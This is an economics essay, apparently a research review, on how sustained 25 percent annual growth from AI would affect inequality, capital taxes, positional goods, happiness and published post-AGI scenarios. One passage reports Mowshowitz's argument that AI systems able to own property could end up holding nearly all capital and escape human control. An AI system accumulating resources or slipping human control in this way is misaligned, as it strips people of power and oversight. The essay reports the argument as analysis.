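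In the United States, wealth is already much more unequal than income. The Gini coefficient is 0 when everyone has the same amount and 1 when one person has everything. Trammell and Patel put the US coefficient at 0.42 for income before redistribution and 0.75 for wealth. About a quarter of Americans own nothing or owe more than they own. If all income came from capital and everyone owned the same mix of assets, the Gini coefficient for income would rise to about 0.75. The highest income coefficient on record for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

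People own different mixes of assets, though. In 2023 the richest 1 percent of Americans owned 54 percent of the shares that households held in public companies, and the poorer half owned 1 percent. Real estate, mostly their own homes, makes up about half of the wealth of that poorer group. Trammell and Patel expect ordinary houses to gain little value from automation, since houses play no part in making robots or computers. Land might eventually gain value, but little of a typical home's value comes from land as such. The median American house costs $411,000, which would buy more than 400 acres of pasture in Montana.

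The best investments may also be closed to small savers. Private companies' share of American corporate capital rose from 8 percent in 2000 to 19 percent, and young AI companies often stay private while they grow fastest. If investors in private companies earned 40 percent a year and everyone else earned 26 percent, after thirty years a dollar invested by the first group would have grown to 24 times as much as a dollar invested by the second.

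Trammell and Patel advise anyone who cares about their relative position to acquire capital early, take unusual risks while still behind, and save almost everything once ahead. The advice to save follows from the Ramsey rule if θ is 1. When capital returns 26 percent a year and the economy grows by 25 percent, an owner who spends more than about 1 percent of their wealth a year will see it grow more slowly than the economy.

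This also weakens another claim. American foundations must generally spend 5 percent of their assets a year, and Trammell and Patel think this rule would hardly restrain foundations when interest rates are many times higher. That is true at a return of 51 percent. But at 26 percent, a foundation that spent 5 percent a year would keep only about a quarter of its original share of the economy after thirty years. How fast fortunes outgrow the economy depends on the gap between the return and the growth rate, which is hard to infer from the growth rate alone.

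### Would the owners keep everything?

In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (2026), the economist Brian Albrecht doubts that workers' share of income would fall to zero, mainly because fast progress makes machines obsolete. If AI hardware loses 30 percent of its value a year and savers want 3 percent for waiting, people will keep adding to capital only if it returns more than 33 percent a year, however much they have already built. Otherwise they will stop, perhaps when capital receives 70 or 80 percent of income.

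The required return on capital is even higher in the central case. Albrecht's 3 percent assumes that consumption is constant in the long run. If consumption grows by 25 percent a year and θ is 1, savers want a 26 percent return, so machines that lose 30 percent of their value a year must return 56 percent. Albrecht's objection is therefore mostly a reason to doubt that 25 percent growth can last. If it does last, capital must be productive enough to earn that return, although workers could still keep part of the income if much of the growth came from better technology.

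The sharper disagreement is about taxes. Trammell and Patel propose a high, progressive tax on capital, which would have to be worldwide because investors could shift their capital between countries so quickly. Suppose an investor has equal amounts in two countries and starts reinvesting all returns in the one with lower taxes. That country would hold twice as much of the investor's capital as the other after about eight years at a 5 percent return, but in less than two years at 26 percent.

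Albrecht replies that even a worldwide tax would fall on workers. If savers insist on 26 percent after tax and the government takes half, capital must earn 52 percent before tax. People would build fewer machines until the remaining ones earned that much, and workers with fewer machines would produce and earn less. This argument is strong while most people still live on wages, but it matters much less once wages are a small part of income. Albrecht's calculation also leaves out what the government does with the money. Suppose the tax cut growth from 25 to 20 percent. After thirty years, average income would be 237 times today's instead of 808 times. A transfer of just 1 percent of that smaller average would still give a household with no wage and no capital 2.4 times today's average income.

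Trammell and Patel agree that their tax would slow growth. They also describe an alternative, a flat tax on consumption whose revenue the government would pay out equally to everyone. It would not discourage saving, but it would let ownership become ever more concentrated.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Dos Capital*, accepts that extreme inequality follows from Trammell and Patel's assumptions but rejects those assumptions. Trammell and Patel assume that humans will keep owning the capital, that governments will respect property rights at any scale, and that people will stay in control of machines smarter than they are. Mowshowitz argues that if AI systems could own property, they would earn the best returns and end up with nearly all the capital. Nobody would then have to honor the claims of people who had bought shares early.

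Mowshowitz is also less troubled by inequality itself. He would happily accept a thousand times his present wealth in a world where other people owned galaxies, but he worries that great wealth turns into political power. In an economy that rich, a very small tax could keep everyone in comfort. But people whose work nobody needed would have little leverage to demand such a tax, and would depend on the goodwill of whoever held power.

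## What would fast growth do to status and happiness?

A small tax could keep everyone comfortable in an economy growing 25 percent a year, but no tax could give everyone the best house in town. How much this would matter depends on how much of people's satisfaction comes from what they have, and how much comes from having more than other people or more than they are used to.

### Why can't growth supply the best address?

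The economist Fred Hirsch introduced the term "positional good" in *Social Limits to Growth* (1976) but never clearly defined it. *What is a positional good?* (Tyssedal, 2025) reconstructs a definition from his examples: a scarce good whose supply can't be increased much, at least for some years, without lowering its quality. Nobody can paint another Rembrandt or make more coastline. A holiday spot is no longer "undiscovered" once enough people find it, and a status symbol no longer confers status once everyone has it.

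Higher incomes do not get people as a group more of the goods that are in fixed supply. Suppose a town of 1,000 households has 100 homes that overlook the sea, and every household would pay up to 20 percent of its income for the view. The richest hundred get the homes, at a rent of about 20 percent of the next richest household's income. If all incomes rise 9.3-fold in ten years, rents rise 9.3-fold too and the same hundred households have the view. If people by then have all the machine-made goods they want and would pay 50 percent of their income for the view, rents rise 23-fold. The owners of the homes receive the money, so the town as a whole is no poorer, but nobody gets a better view for the extra rent. Spending more on things in fixed supply also makes 25 percent growth harder to sustain, just as spending more on haircuts does.

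Competition for good jobs is more wasteful. If a hundred people want ten leadership posts and each spends two more years studying to stand out, the same ten probably win, and the town has given up 200 years of work or leisure. Hirsch called this a lengthening of the obstacle course. As Tyssedal points out, such competition doesn't require envy or vanity; people may want the sea view only because they like the sea.

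The economist Robert Frank uses the same term differently, for goods that people judge by comparison. A pair of headphones sounds worse after you have tried a better pair, even if nobody else is listening. Growth can give everyone better headphones, but rapid growth would also keep making last year's pair disappointing.

Hirsch expected growth to end in frustration, because people whose basic needs are met turn to goods that most of them can't have. Lee (2016), in *Fred Hirsch's Social Limits to Growth*, accepts that some goods are limited but finds this conclusion needlessly gloomy. Many of the limits can be eased over time. A city can build another pleasant suburb, and a government can turn farmland back into forest. The concert promoter Live Nation drew a record 159 million people to its shows in 2025, while the price of attending kept rising, according to Fortune's *AI doesn't end scarcity,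 it relocates it* (2026). Promoters can add shows and arenas, but each show has only one front row, and a singer can perform on only so many nights.

Top ranks are the hardest to multiply, since only one person in ten can be in the top tenth of anything. But people can rank themselves in more than one way. Willemyns argues in *At least you're likable* that a world where human presence is the scarce good need not have a single master ranking, because every field has its own heroes. With more free time, people could start more choirs, chess clubs and gardening contests, each with its own first place. This would help people who care about standing well among those they know, but not someone who wants to live on the most expensive street.

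### Have people in growing economies become more satisfied?

Surveys usually measure satisfaction by asking people to rate their lives, often on a scale from 0 (the worst possible life) to 10 (the best). Richard Easterlin, the first economist to study such data, noticed in 1974 that richer people were happier than poorer people at any given time, but that Americans had not become steadily happier as the country grew richer. *The Easterlin Paradox* (Easterlin and O'Connor, 2025) makes the same claim for countries in general. The usual explanation is that people compare their incomes with other people's, or with what they had before.

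The economists Betsey Stevenson and Justin Wolfers disputed the second half of the paradox in 2008. Later, with Daniel Sacks, they combined newer surveys with historical ones and found strong evidence that well-being and GDP grow together. More recent data seem to support them. *Easterlin paradox* (Clancy 2026) uses surveys from 156 countries between 2010 and 2024. Across countries, a doubling of income per head goes with about half a point more on the ladder. Within a country over time, after removing changes common to all countries, a doubling goes with 0.9 points more. But in 41 percent of the countries, satisfaction was lower when income was higher, and in Africa this was the typical case.

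Much of the disagreement is about how long a period to study. O'Connor (2026), in *The Easterlin Paradox*, replies that studies of this kind mostly pick up booms and recessions. Happiness falls in a recession and recovers afterwards, so it tracks GDP for a few years even if people end up no happier. O'Connor argues that a proper test compares trends over at least ten years, and preferably over a full business cycle. Clancy also suspects that recessions and recoveries explain why the link within countries is so strong. Over the longer run, Nigeria's output per head more than quintupled between 1990 and 2012 while life satisfaction fell. The Economics Observatory describes a study that found no significant link between income growth and happiness growth in high-income countries from 2009 to 2019.

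Both results may be a poor guide to what would happen at 25 percent growth. Clancy's line puts a country with about $60,000 per head at 7.1 on the ladder. If income doubled every 3.1 years and each doubling added half a point, the country would reach 10, the top of the scale, in about 18 years. Before then, the relationship would have to flatten or people would have to raise their idea of the best possible life.

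Easterlin's side has evidence that small differences in growth hardly affect happiness, but this does not show that a tenfold difference would hardly matter. The largest estimate that O'Connor reports implies that growing one percentage point faster would take about 100 years to raise average happiness by one point, so the choice between 2 and 3 percent growth looks unimportant. Growth in the central case is 22.5 percentage points faster than ordinary growth. If the effect grew in proportion, happiness would rise by a point in four and a half years. Founders Pledge's *Does Economic Growth Meaningfully Improve Well-being?* gives a smaller estimate from the same research, 0.001 points of happiness a year for each extra percentage point of growth. At that rate, the same rise would take 44 years. Both calculations apply the estimates far beyond the growth rates they were based on, and there may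 be no link between growth and happiness at all.

### China from 1990 to 2010

China is the best place to look for the effects of very fast growth, because its output per head rose at least fourfold between 1990 and 2010. *China's life satisfaction, 1990–2010* (Easterlin, Morgan and colleagues, 2012) compared six series of surveys. Based on differences between countries, the researchers would have expected satisfaction to rise by 0.6 to 1 point on a ten-point scale. In the longest series, the World Values Survey, satisfaction fell by 0.76 points between 1990 and 2001, then partly recovered, and was still 0.53 points lower in 2007 than in 1990.

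Satisfaction fell most among the poor. In 1990, 65 percent of the poorest group and 68 percent of the richest reported high satisfaction, according to Solar Daily's news report on the study. By 2010, only 42 percent of the poorest did, while satisfaction among the richest had risen.

Easterlin and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to unemployment and the loss of social protection. State firms in cities had given their workers jobs for life, along with housing, health care, child care and pensions. From 1994 the government let these firms dismiss workers on a huge scale, and satisfaction reached its lowest point at about the same time as unemployment peaked, between 2000 and 2005. People who kept their jobs probably suffered too, because they worried about losing them.

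The finding depends heavily on the first survey. China's average score in 1990 was 7.29, which placed it 18th among 35 countries in satisfaction but 33rd in income. Easterlin and colleagues defend the figure by noting that every social group scored above 7 and that the Soviet Union's score had been nearly the same. In a commentary published with the study, Knight mentions a broader doubt, that one person's 7 may not mean the same as another's. The finding also depends on the starting year. In surveys by the Pew Research Center, which began in 2002, when unemployment was near its peak, China's average rose from 5.27 to 5.85 by 2010. Clancy's line would predict a rise of about 0.5 points over those eight years with growth of 8 percent a year, so from 2002 on China looks like an ordinary case of people becoming more satisfied as they get richer.

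China's experience shows that fast growth can fail to make up for lost jobs and security, even when average pay is rising quickly, though it does not show that fast growth itself makes people unhappy. This is worrying for AI-driven growth, which comes with 12 percent unemployment in the extreme scenario from Anthropic's economists. O'Connor quotes Easterlin's conclusion that full employment and safety nets raise happiness, whether or not growth does.

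### Is fast growth itself unpleasant?

The economists Carol Graham and Eduardo Lora found that, among countries with similar incomes, people were less satisfied where growth had recently been faster. They called this the "paradox of unhappy growth", and Angus Deaton found a similar pattern in the Gallup World Poll. Clancy (2026), in *Economic growth and happiness*, repeated the test for 147 countries in 2019. At a given income, each extra percentage point of annual growth over the previous 15 years was associated with 0.06 points less satisfaction. Growth over the previous one or three years made no difference. Growth over the previous eight years was associated with lower satisfaction in 2011 but not in 2019. There was also no clear effect among nine regions of the United States.

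Even at face value, the result implies that faster growth goes with a net gain in satisfaction. Growing one percentage point faster for 15 years makes a country 16 percent richer than it would otherwise be, which in the same data goes with 0.11 points more satisfaction. The penalty takes away about half of that gain. The penalty may also not be real. If two countries have the same income today, the one that grew faster was poorer 15 years ago. Its people may still have fewer savings, worse health and older schools, and their satisfaction may need time to catch up. With 25 percent growth, everyone would live in a country that had been much poorer very recently.

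### How quickly would people get used to it?

Suppose people compare their consumption, *C*, with a standard, *H*, that they have become used to. The standard moves towards actual consumption at a rate *a*, so that each year it rises by about *a*(*C* − *H*). If consumption grows at a steady rate *g*, the standard eventually grows at the same rate but stays behind. Its yearly rise is then *gH*, so

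*gH* = *a*(*C* − *H*), which gives *C*/*H* = 1 + *g*/*a*.

As with the age of buildings, growth of 25 percent a year enters the formula as 22.3 percent because it compounds continuously.

| Rate of adaptation, *a* | Time to get used to half of a change | *C*/*H* at 2.5% growth | *C*/*H* at 25% growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 7 years | 1.25 | 3.23 |
| 0.5 | 1.4 years | 1.05 | 1.45 |
| 2 | 4 months | 1.01 | 1.11 |

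With *a* at 0.5, people in the fast economy always consume about 45 percent more than they are used to, compared with 5 percent more in the slow one. If only this ratio matters for satisfaction, they are as satisfied as someone in the slow economy who has just had a 38 percent raise. But further growth doesn't make them any more satisfied, because the ratio is still 1.45 in year thirty, when they consume 808 times as much as at the start.

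People also lose the benefit if growth slows. Suppose it drops from 25 to 2.5 percent a year. The ratio falls to 1.25 after one year and 1.11 after three, and eventually settles at 1.05. Consumption keeps rising, but by this measure people lose as much as if it had fallen by 27 percent. A government could lose an election because growth slowed, even if the previous decade was the richest in history.

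Actual recessions hurt more than this model implies. *The Asymmetric Experience of Positive and Negative Economic Growth* (De Neve, Ward and colleagues, 2017) draws on surveys from more than 150 countries, four decades of European data and answers from 2.3 million Americans. Well-being responded more than twice as strongly to a shrinking economy as to a growing one. Nobody has tested whether people used to 25 percent growth would react to 2.5 percent as if it were a recession.

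The model also fits poorly with the evidence on unhappy growth. It predicts that, at the same income, people in faster-growing countries should be more satisfied, but Clancy found no sign of this. One possible reason is that people get used to growth itself. Someone who expects a 25 percent raise every year takes no special pleasure in getting it and is angry at getting 20 percent. Another is that the upheaval that comes with fast growth cancels out the pleasure.

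### Standing still and starting late

At 25 percent growth, average income nearly doubles in three years, so a household that starts at the average and gets no raise in that time falls to 51 percent of the average. At 2.5 percent growth, the same fall takes 27 years. An illness, a long parental leave or a failed business could therefore lower people's relative income as much as a whole career of stagnant pay does now. They could still buy everything they bought before, and probably more of anything machines make, but they could no longer outbid their old neighbors for a home.

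Differences between generations would be much larger. At 25 percent annual growth, someone who starts work thirty years after a parent did would enter an economy 808 times as large, compared with about twice as large at ordinary growth. If pay grew as fast as the economy, the child would earn the parent's first annual salary in under three hours of work. A child born ten years after a sibling would grow up with about nine times the household income their family had when the older sibling was the same age.

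Seniority would bring much less wealth than it does now. If growth has been 2.5 percent, a person who has just retired after forty years on average pay has earned a total of about 25 times the current average salary. If growth has been 25 percent, the total is only 4 times the current average, because pay was far lower in nearly all of those years. A newcomer on average pay would overtake the retiree's lifetime earnings in a little over three years instead of almost twenty. These figures leave out returns on savings, which could keep older people ahead if they had invested early.

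For the same reason, the value of an inheritance would depend mostly on its form. Suppose a grandmother leaves five years' worth of average income, and prices are stable. If her heirs kept it in cash, after ten years it would be worth about half a year's average income. Shares that kept pace with the economy would still be worth five years' income, and so would a house by the sea if people kept spending the same share of their income on such homes. Families who bought the best locations before the boom could pass on a position that later arrivals could hardly reach through their earnings.

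Children might also start giving money to their parents. If the child with 808 times the parent's starting pay gave the parent 1 percent of it, the parent would receive about eight times their own starting pay. Many parents would enjoy that, though some would find it hard to depend on a 25-year-old.

The young might still not feel rich. O'Connor notes that people's comparison groups change with their education, workplace and neighborhood. Most people starting work would compare themselves with others their own age, who would also be 808 times as rich as their parents.

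### Would abundance outweigh envy?

A reader of an online post by Trammell worried about being worse off if their own income rose only a little while some other people's rose enormously. Trammell guessed that for most people, much longer lives and a huge supply of amazing goods would outweigh the jealousy, "but who knows".

A simple formula shows what the answer depends on. Let satisfaction be

ln(own income) − *b* × ln(average income),

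where *b* measures how much other people's incomes matter. If *b* is 0, people care only about what they have. If it is 1, they care only about how they compare, and growth that everyone shares does nothing for them, as in the strict form of Easterlin's paradox.

When everyone's income rises at the same rate, people end up clearly more satisfied unless *b* is almost exactly 1. Even if *b* is 0.9, thirty years of 25 percent growth, which multiplies incomes 808-fold, would add as much satisfaction as nearly doubling one person's income while everyone else's stayed the same. But someone whose income rises only tenfold while the average rises 808-fold ends up less satisfied if *b* is above 0.34. Trammell's guess is therefore fairly safe for growth that people share, and much less safe for the very unequal growth that full automation could bring. In the same discussion, Trammell suggested that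 full automation might lead to so much redistribution that inequality would shrink, because taxing robots doesn't discourage anyone from working.

Some of the pleasure people take in having things seems to come from other people's lack of them, so growth cannot give everyone this pleasure. In Imas and Madarasz's (2021) theory, a person enjoys something more when they know that others want it and can't have it. Imas notes that the buyers were anonymous in the experiment where willingness to pay doubled, so they could not have been trying to impress anyone.

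Trammell's mention of longer lives may be the best argument on the other side. According to O'Connor, Easterlin believed that people get used to money and compare what they have with what others have, but do both much less with health and family life. A cure for dementia, for example, is no less valuable to one family because other families benefit from it too. If Easterlin was right, 25 percent growth would do more for happiness through medicine and time with family than through possessions, even though possessions could easily account for more of the measured growth.

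### Would the pursuit of status keep people in work?

The wish to stand out could also give people a reason to go on hiring each other. In *A world without work?*, Alfano and Maffettone (2025) imagine a machine that makes any product for free. Once everybody has one, designer shoes no longer impress anyone, because anyone can have the same pair. People who still want to show their rank turn to things that require other people's time, which the machine cannot make. They would have to offer largely their own time in exchange, since nothing else would be scarce. People would therefore keep working even though nobody needed to work for food or shelter.

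*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) predicts that when production no longer needs labor, a verified human contribution will become a luxury and a mark of status, much as people already pay extra for live theater and handmade goods because nobody can mass-produce them. This would require a reliable way to prove that a person was involved, since machines could imitate the small flaws of handmade work.

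One reader of Imas's essay on relational work objected that if only a few people can afford such services, far more people will offer them than buy them, and the result could be closer to feudalism than to a thriving market. Part of this follows from arithmetic, because however rich a society becomes, its members can't on average receive more hours of service than they give. The economist Roy Harrod made a related point in 1958, when he listed mansions that need a large staff among the pleasures the majority could never have.

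The desire for status could create a great many jobs for personal attendants only if incomes were very unequal. If the richest 1 percent of households each employed 20 people, they would need one worker for every five households in the population. If incomes were equal, people could still teach, perform and cook for one another, but nobody could afford a staff of 20 at average pay.

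## Do published post-AGI scenarios describe the growth they assert?

Most people who predict extreme growth write mainly about research, medicine or war, and mention daily life only in passing. Readers can still check these scenarios for consistency, because a growth rate and an end date imply an income level, and prices, work, homes, interest rates and status should have changed to match. After ten years of 25 percent growth, incomes should be about nine times today's and the interest rate on a new mortgage should be far above 6 percent, unless the author explains why not.

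A scenario can contradict itself about growth in two ways. It may show people living much as they do now even though the economy has grown many times over, or machines doing nearly everything while economic growth hardly speeds up. Leaving a subject out is not a contradiction, but readers can learn less from a scenario that does so.

### Amodei's two essays

The growth rates now associated with Dario Amodei began as a hope for poor countries. His essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) describes the five to ten years after companies build AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and can run as millions of copies. In his "dream scenario", developing economies would grow by 20 percent a year, half from better economic decisions made with AI's help and half from the spread of new technology. The essay gives no rate for rich countries.

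Amodei writes that this growth would bring sub-Saharan Africa, where output per head is about $2,000, to China's present level in five to ten years. Ten years at 20 percent would nearly do that, raising output per head to $12,400, compared with China's $13,000 or so, though population growth would add a year or two. He also expects much of the rest of the developing world to pass the present American level of about $75,000, which is harder to achieve at that rate. Only countries that start above $12,000 can get there in ten years. China and Mexico might, but India, which starts at less than $3,000, would reach about $17,000 and would have to grow by about 40 percent a year to pass $75,000.

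In Amodei's essay, daily life in rich countries changes mostly through medicine. Doctors can treat most physical and mental illness, and people live much longer. Cheap cures add little to GDP, so a decade of them doesn't imply any particular growth rate, and Amodei is consistent in not giving one. He doesn't discuss rents or interest rates. His examples of good ways to spend time without producing economic value are playing video games, swimming, walking and talking to friends, none of which costs much now.

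Amodei's account of work implies a growth rate. He expects that while AI does 90 percent of a job, people will expand the remaining 10 percent until it employs almost everyone. Each worker would then get about ten times as much done. If that happened throughout the economy over ten years, growth would be 26 percent a year, and pay could rise with it. He thinks the present economic system will stop making sense once AI is cheap and good at everything, and he mentions a universal basic income as one small part of whatever replaces it.

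In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Amodei no longer limits his hope for rapid growth to poor countries. He recalls having suggested that sustained growth of 10 to 20 percent a year may be possible. Moll and Imas cite another version, from The New York Times, of 10 to 15 percent. Amodei also expects a "century of scientific and economic progress compressed into a decade". A century of growth at 2 percent a year multiplies income by 7.2. Achieving that in a decade takes growth of about 22 percent a year, slightly above the top of his range. At 10 percent a year, a decade would hold only about 48 years' worth of growth at 2 percent.

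On jobs, the later essay comes much closer to describing what 20 percent growth might involve. Amodei repeats the argument about the remaining 10 percent, but now thinks it probably won't hold for AI. He predicts that AI could displace half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years. People who lost work in finance could once have moved to consulting or law, he writes, but AI is getting better at all three at once. It also seems to overtake less able workers first, and they cannot solve that by retraining. He suggests that companies might keep paying employees who no longer contribute. At his growth rates, this would quickly become easier to afford. If a firm grew with the economy and kept its present staff on their present pay, the share of its revenue spent on them would fall after ten years to between a sixth and two fifths of what it is now.

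His figures for wealth fit less well. Amodei imagines AI companies and their suppliers earning about $3 trillion a year, being worth about $30 trillion and creating personal fortunes "well into the trillions". He compares these with John D. Rockefeller's fortune, which was about 2 percent of American GDP. But he measures future fortunes against today's US GDP of about $30 trillion, which 10 percent growth would increase by $3 trillion in one year. After ten years of growth at 10 to 20 percent, a fortune of $1.6 trillion to $3.7 trillion would be 2 percent of GDP, the same share as Rockefeller's. Such fortunes would be alarming only if they appeared early, before most of the growth, or kept rising faster than GDP. Amodei may well expect that, since he warns of individuals who own appreciable fractions of GDP.

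### A thousandfold rise in manufacturing

*A History of the Future, 2025-2040* (L Rudolf L, 2025), first published as a three-part blog series, gives far more detail about daily life and far more numbers to check. In the scenario's early 2030s, AI is far better than people at mathematics and programming and better than any person at sales calls, yet GDP grows by only 5 percent a year. Robots then build more robots, and by 2040 world manufacturing output is worth more than a thousand times what it was in 2025.

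L Rudolf L gives several reasons why growth stays slow despite highly capable AI. AI systems are still no better than people at long projects with unclear goals. Firms hire nobody new, but mass layoffs can provoke online mobs and political trouble, so many office workers keep their jobs. They approve the AI's work and spend the rest of the day chatting or on their phones. Some laws also require a human to approve decisions. Daniel Kokotajlo, who led the team behind the scenario *AI 2027*, commented that he had wondered why 5 percent growth had not already become much faster, until he read about AI's weakness at long projects. He still thought AI companies would probably fix that weakness.

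The second phase is far faster than anything in Amodei's essays. If manufacturing grew by 5 percent a year until 2032, it would then have to grow by about 127 percent a year to reach 1,000 times its original level by 2040. Robot labor grows faster still, from the work of 1 billion people in 2035 to that of 4.5 trillion in 2040, doubling about every five months. There would be one robot worker for every nine people on Earth in 2035 and nearly 500 for each person in 2040.

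GDP growth is much less clear, because manufacturing is only about a sixth of world output. If nothing else changed, output in 2040 would be about 170 times the 2025 level at 2025 prices, which is growth of 41 percent a year. If people instead kept spending a sixth of their money on manufactured goods as these became cheaper, measured GDP would only triple, which is 8 percent a year. Growth of 25 percent a year falls between the two and would multiply output by 28. So even a scenario with a thousand times as many manufactured goods need not show "explosive growth" in its GDP statistics.

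Life for most people in the scenario improves far less than output because most of the new output goes to rivalry between the United States and China, competition for status among the very rich, and AI activity that no human follows. In 2034 the Chinese government tells its citizens to accept stagnant living standards, at about $37,000 a head, while it builds robots. It later guarantees them the equivalent of about $40,000 a year. If output per head rose a hundredfold from $37,000, that guarantee would cost about 1 percent of output. Heavy investment or an arms race could reduce consumption's share of output, and the scenario shows an extreme case.

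L Rudolf L also expects governments to spend roughly 1 percent of output on people by then. If output has grown a hundredfold, 1 percent of it equals everything the economy produces today, so a "small trickle" could eventually make everyone comfortable, as L Rudolf L hopes. Billions of people are still poor in the scenario's 2040, but this is compatible with its growth, because robots defend their rulers, who no longer need anybody's work or consent.

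Some of the scenario's details don't fit the growth it asserts. It treats its "many trillionaires" as people who can do extraordinary things, each commanding tens of millions of robots. At 2025 prices, world manufacturing alone would be worth about $18,000 trillion a year by 2040, so a trillion dollars would buy half an hour of that output. Ten million robots would be 1/450,000 of the total. These people would be enormously rich by today's standards, as in Amodei's essay, but minor figures in their own economy.

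The scenario's treatment of credit is also weak. Joe Smith of Prescott, Arizona, a typical small businessman in the scenario, borrows from the government to buy ten plumbing robots and lives on what they earn. Private lenders could by then invest in factories that double their output within a year, so they would want interest of around 100 percent to lend to a plumber instead. A government could charge less, but it would be giving Smith a very large subsidy. L Rudolf L presents the scheme as a way to support people without calling it welfare, which is fair, but an interest rate so far below the market's would make the subsidy fairly obvious.

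Energy would also be a constraint. Industry uses about a third of the world's energy. If energy per product stayed the same, a thousandfold rise in manufacturing would need about 333 times today's total energy use, which is as much as Binder estimates solar panels on all the world's land could supply. In the scenario, machines have taken over the Sahara, the Australian outback, Xinjiang and Antarctica. These regions make up about a ninth of the world's land, excluding Antarctica, which gets little sun. Factories would therefore have to use about a ninth as much energy per product, or get much of their energy from elsewhere. The scenario has fusion engines by 2037, but supplying all this energy by fusion would eventually warm the planet by roughly 10 degrees Celsius, counting feedbacks such as extra water vapor.

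*A History of the Future, 2025-2040* reflects the limited supply of positional goods such as status better than the other texts do. Few people in its scenario can earn their way up, so marrying into a family that owns property, shares or a robot license becomes a common ambition. Others look for achievement in virtual reality games, or give up on earning an income and move to places where homes are extremely cheap. One would expect such places to exist once people no longer have to live near a job.

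Other readers thought the scenario too slow. One commenter noted that carmakers in the 2020s could build a factory in about a year, and that the factory could produce roughly its own weight in material in another year. Starting from one square mile, machines that doubled every year would cover Mars in about 25 years, close to the scenario's date of 2055. The commenter accepted this pace for technology slightly better than today's, but expected AI by 2040 to design machines that double in a week or less, as algae do. L Rudolf L replied that AI research does speed up in the scenario, and that people stop noticing because intelligence is no longer the bottleneck.

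### Altman, Aschenbrenner and Hanson

*The Gentle Singularity* (2025), by OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman, gives no growth rate. Altman writes that in the most important ways the 2030s "may not be wildly different", since people will still love their families, play games and swim in lakes. He adds that in other very important ways the decade is "likely going to be wildly different", a line that the short story *2030 "City of Sparks" an AI Love Story* quotes at its end. Karger and colleagues quote his prediction that "whole classes of jobs" will disappear while the world gets much richer.

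Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, objects that Altman sets a low bar by predicting that people will still love their families and swim in lakes, because people did so in 1000 BCE. Output has since grown by a factor of many thousands. If these activities continued through that growth, their continuing in the 2030s would be compatible with annual growth of 2 percent, 25 percent or none. Growth of 25 percent would affect who could afford a house by the lake, how many people were free to swim there on a weekday, and what they did for a living.

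Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, by contrast, gives a growth rate, from 30 percent a year up to several doublings a year, but hardly mentions everyday life. It is about the race to build superintelligence and keep it out of hostile hands. Two doublings a year for a decade would multiply output by about a million. If energy use kept pace, within seven years it would exceed all the sunlight that reaches Earth, so such growth would have to be brief or extend beyond the planet. In either case, a household couldn't work out what to expect from the growth rate alone.

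In *The Age of Em* (2016), the economist Robin Hanson imagines that people learn to run software copies of human brains, which he calls ems. Ems do nearly all the work, and the economy doubles about once a month. Hanson uses standard economics and other sciences to derive wages, cities, careers and family life from these assumptions. Because anyone can copy a skilled worker cheaply, em wages fall almost to the cost of running an em. Biological humans cannot compete with ems for work, so they live on what they own.

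If an economy doubled every month, the consequences would be hard to overlook. It would be 64 times as large by the end of a six-month building project and 4,096 times as large after a year. Under the Ramsey rule, with consumption growing at the same pace, a lender might want to be repaid double after a month. At 25 percent a year, the same effects take about 37 times as long, so an author can tell a whole story without having to address them. The drawbacks of Hanson's method are that all his results depend on his assumption about brain copies and that most of the lives in his book belong to software. But a reader who disagrees can see which assumption to change.

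### Why do economists expect 4 percent growth from machines that surpass people?

In the survey by Karger and colleagues, AI seems too capable for the growth forecast. Between October 2025 and February 2026, they questioned 69 economists, 52 people who work on AI in industry or policy, 38 forecasters with a record of accuracy and 401 members of the public. Participants forecast the American economy under three scenarios for what AI can do by 2030. In the "rapid" scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks. It finishes years of research in months or days, writes prizewinning books, and runs robots that can work in any home or factory. An ability counts only if AI can use it as cheaply and reliably as people work today.

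Economists gave this scenario a 14 percent chance. If it happens, the median economist expects growth of 3.5 percent a year to 2050, and experts of all kinds expect about 4 percent. Under those conditions, the median economist also expects the share of adults who work or look for work to fall to 55 percent by 2050, and the richest tenth of households to own 80 percent of the wealth. Economists' 80 percent range for growth in 2050 runs from 1 to 7 percent. Even at 7 percent, the economy would take about ten years to double.

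At 3.5 percent, the economy would be worth $54.7 trillion in 2050, 25 percent more than the economists expect without assuming rapid progress. In the bottleneck formula used earlier, with the strict elasticity of 0.3 and workers free to change tasks, an economy grows by 25 percent when machines take over about a seventh of the work people still do. Real machines would have to take over more than that, because the formula assumes infinitely productive ones, but a seventh is much less than "most tasks".

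In their written reasons, the economists focus on what happens between an invention and its use. Electricity and computers took decades to raise productivity. Power stations, data centers and robot factories take years to build. Firms reorganize slowly, the population is aging, and trade wars or political unrest could cancel some of the gains. Several economists pointed out that no developed economy has sustained double-digit growth. The survey supports such caution, because it reminded participants that the scenarios describe what AI can do and that regulation or social norms might delay its use.

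Some economists also reasoned that GDP would be lower if many people stopped working. Losing those workers would matter if production still depended on them. If robots do the same work as cheaply, output falls very little when a worker leaves.

Tom Cunningham, an economist who used to work at OpenAI, thinks the forecasts show that people do not take the premise seriously. His unfinished draft, *Taking AGI Literally* (2026), defines AGI as the ability to do every task that any person can do, including physical work through a robot. He starts with 100 million artificial workers in the United States, about one for each high-end AI chip likely to exist in 2030, and assumes their number doubles every year.

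Cunningham estimates that output would then grow by a third a year, before any increase in capital. This is a mistake, because in the standard formula he uses, with a labor share of two thirds, doubling the workforce raises output by 59 percent. But the combined workforce would not double at first, because the United States already has about 170 million workers. With machines and buildings held fixed, output would grow by 23 percent in the first year, 33 percent in the second and 43 percent in the third. The extra output would then pay for more capital, and Cunningham expects the whole economy to double roughly every year until land, energy or minerals run short.

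His answer to the economists' point about slow adoption is the most useful part of the draft. Suppose that what the economy could produce doubles every year, but firms adopt so slowly that each year they close only 3.5 percent of the gap between actual and potential output. At that rate, closing half of a fixed gap would take 20 years. Actual output grows by 3.5 percent in the first year, the same as the economists' forecast, then by 10 percent in the second, 21 percent in the third and 56 percent in the fifth. Growth speeds up because the gap keeps getting larger.

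If potential output instead grew by 25 percent a year, the same delay would keep actual growth below 20 percent for about 14 years. Growth would still average 13 or 14 percent over twenty years. Slow adoption can therefore explain low growth in 2030, but it cannot by itself explain 3.5 percent growth through 2050.

Cunningham also rejects the suggestion that forecasts are moderate because AGI might either help or wreck the economy. If that were the reason, the pessimistic end of the range should be lower with rapid progress than without it, but he finds it is mostly higher.

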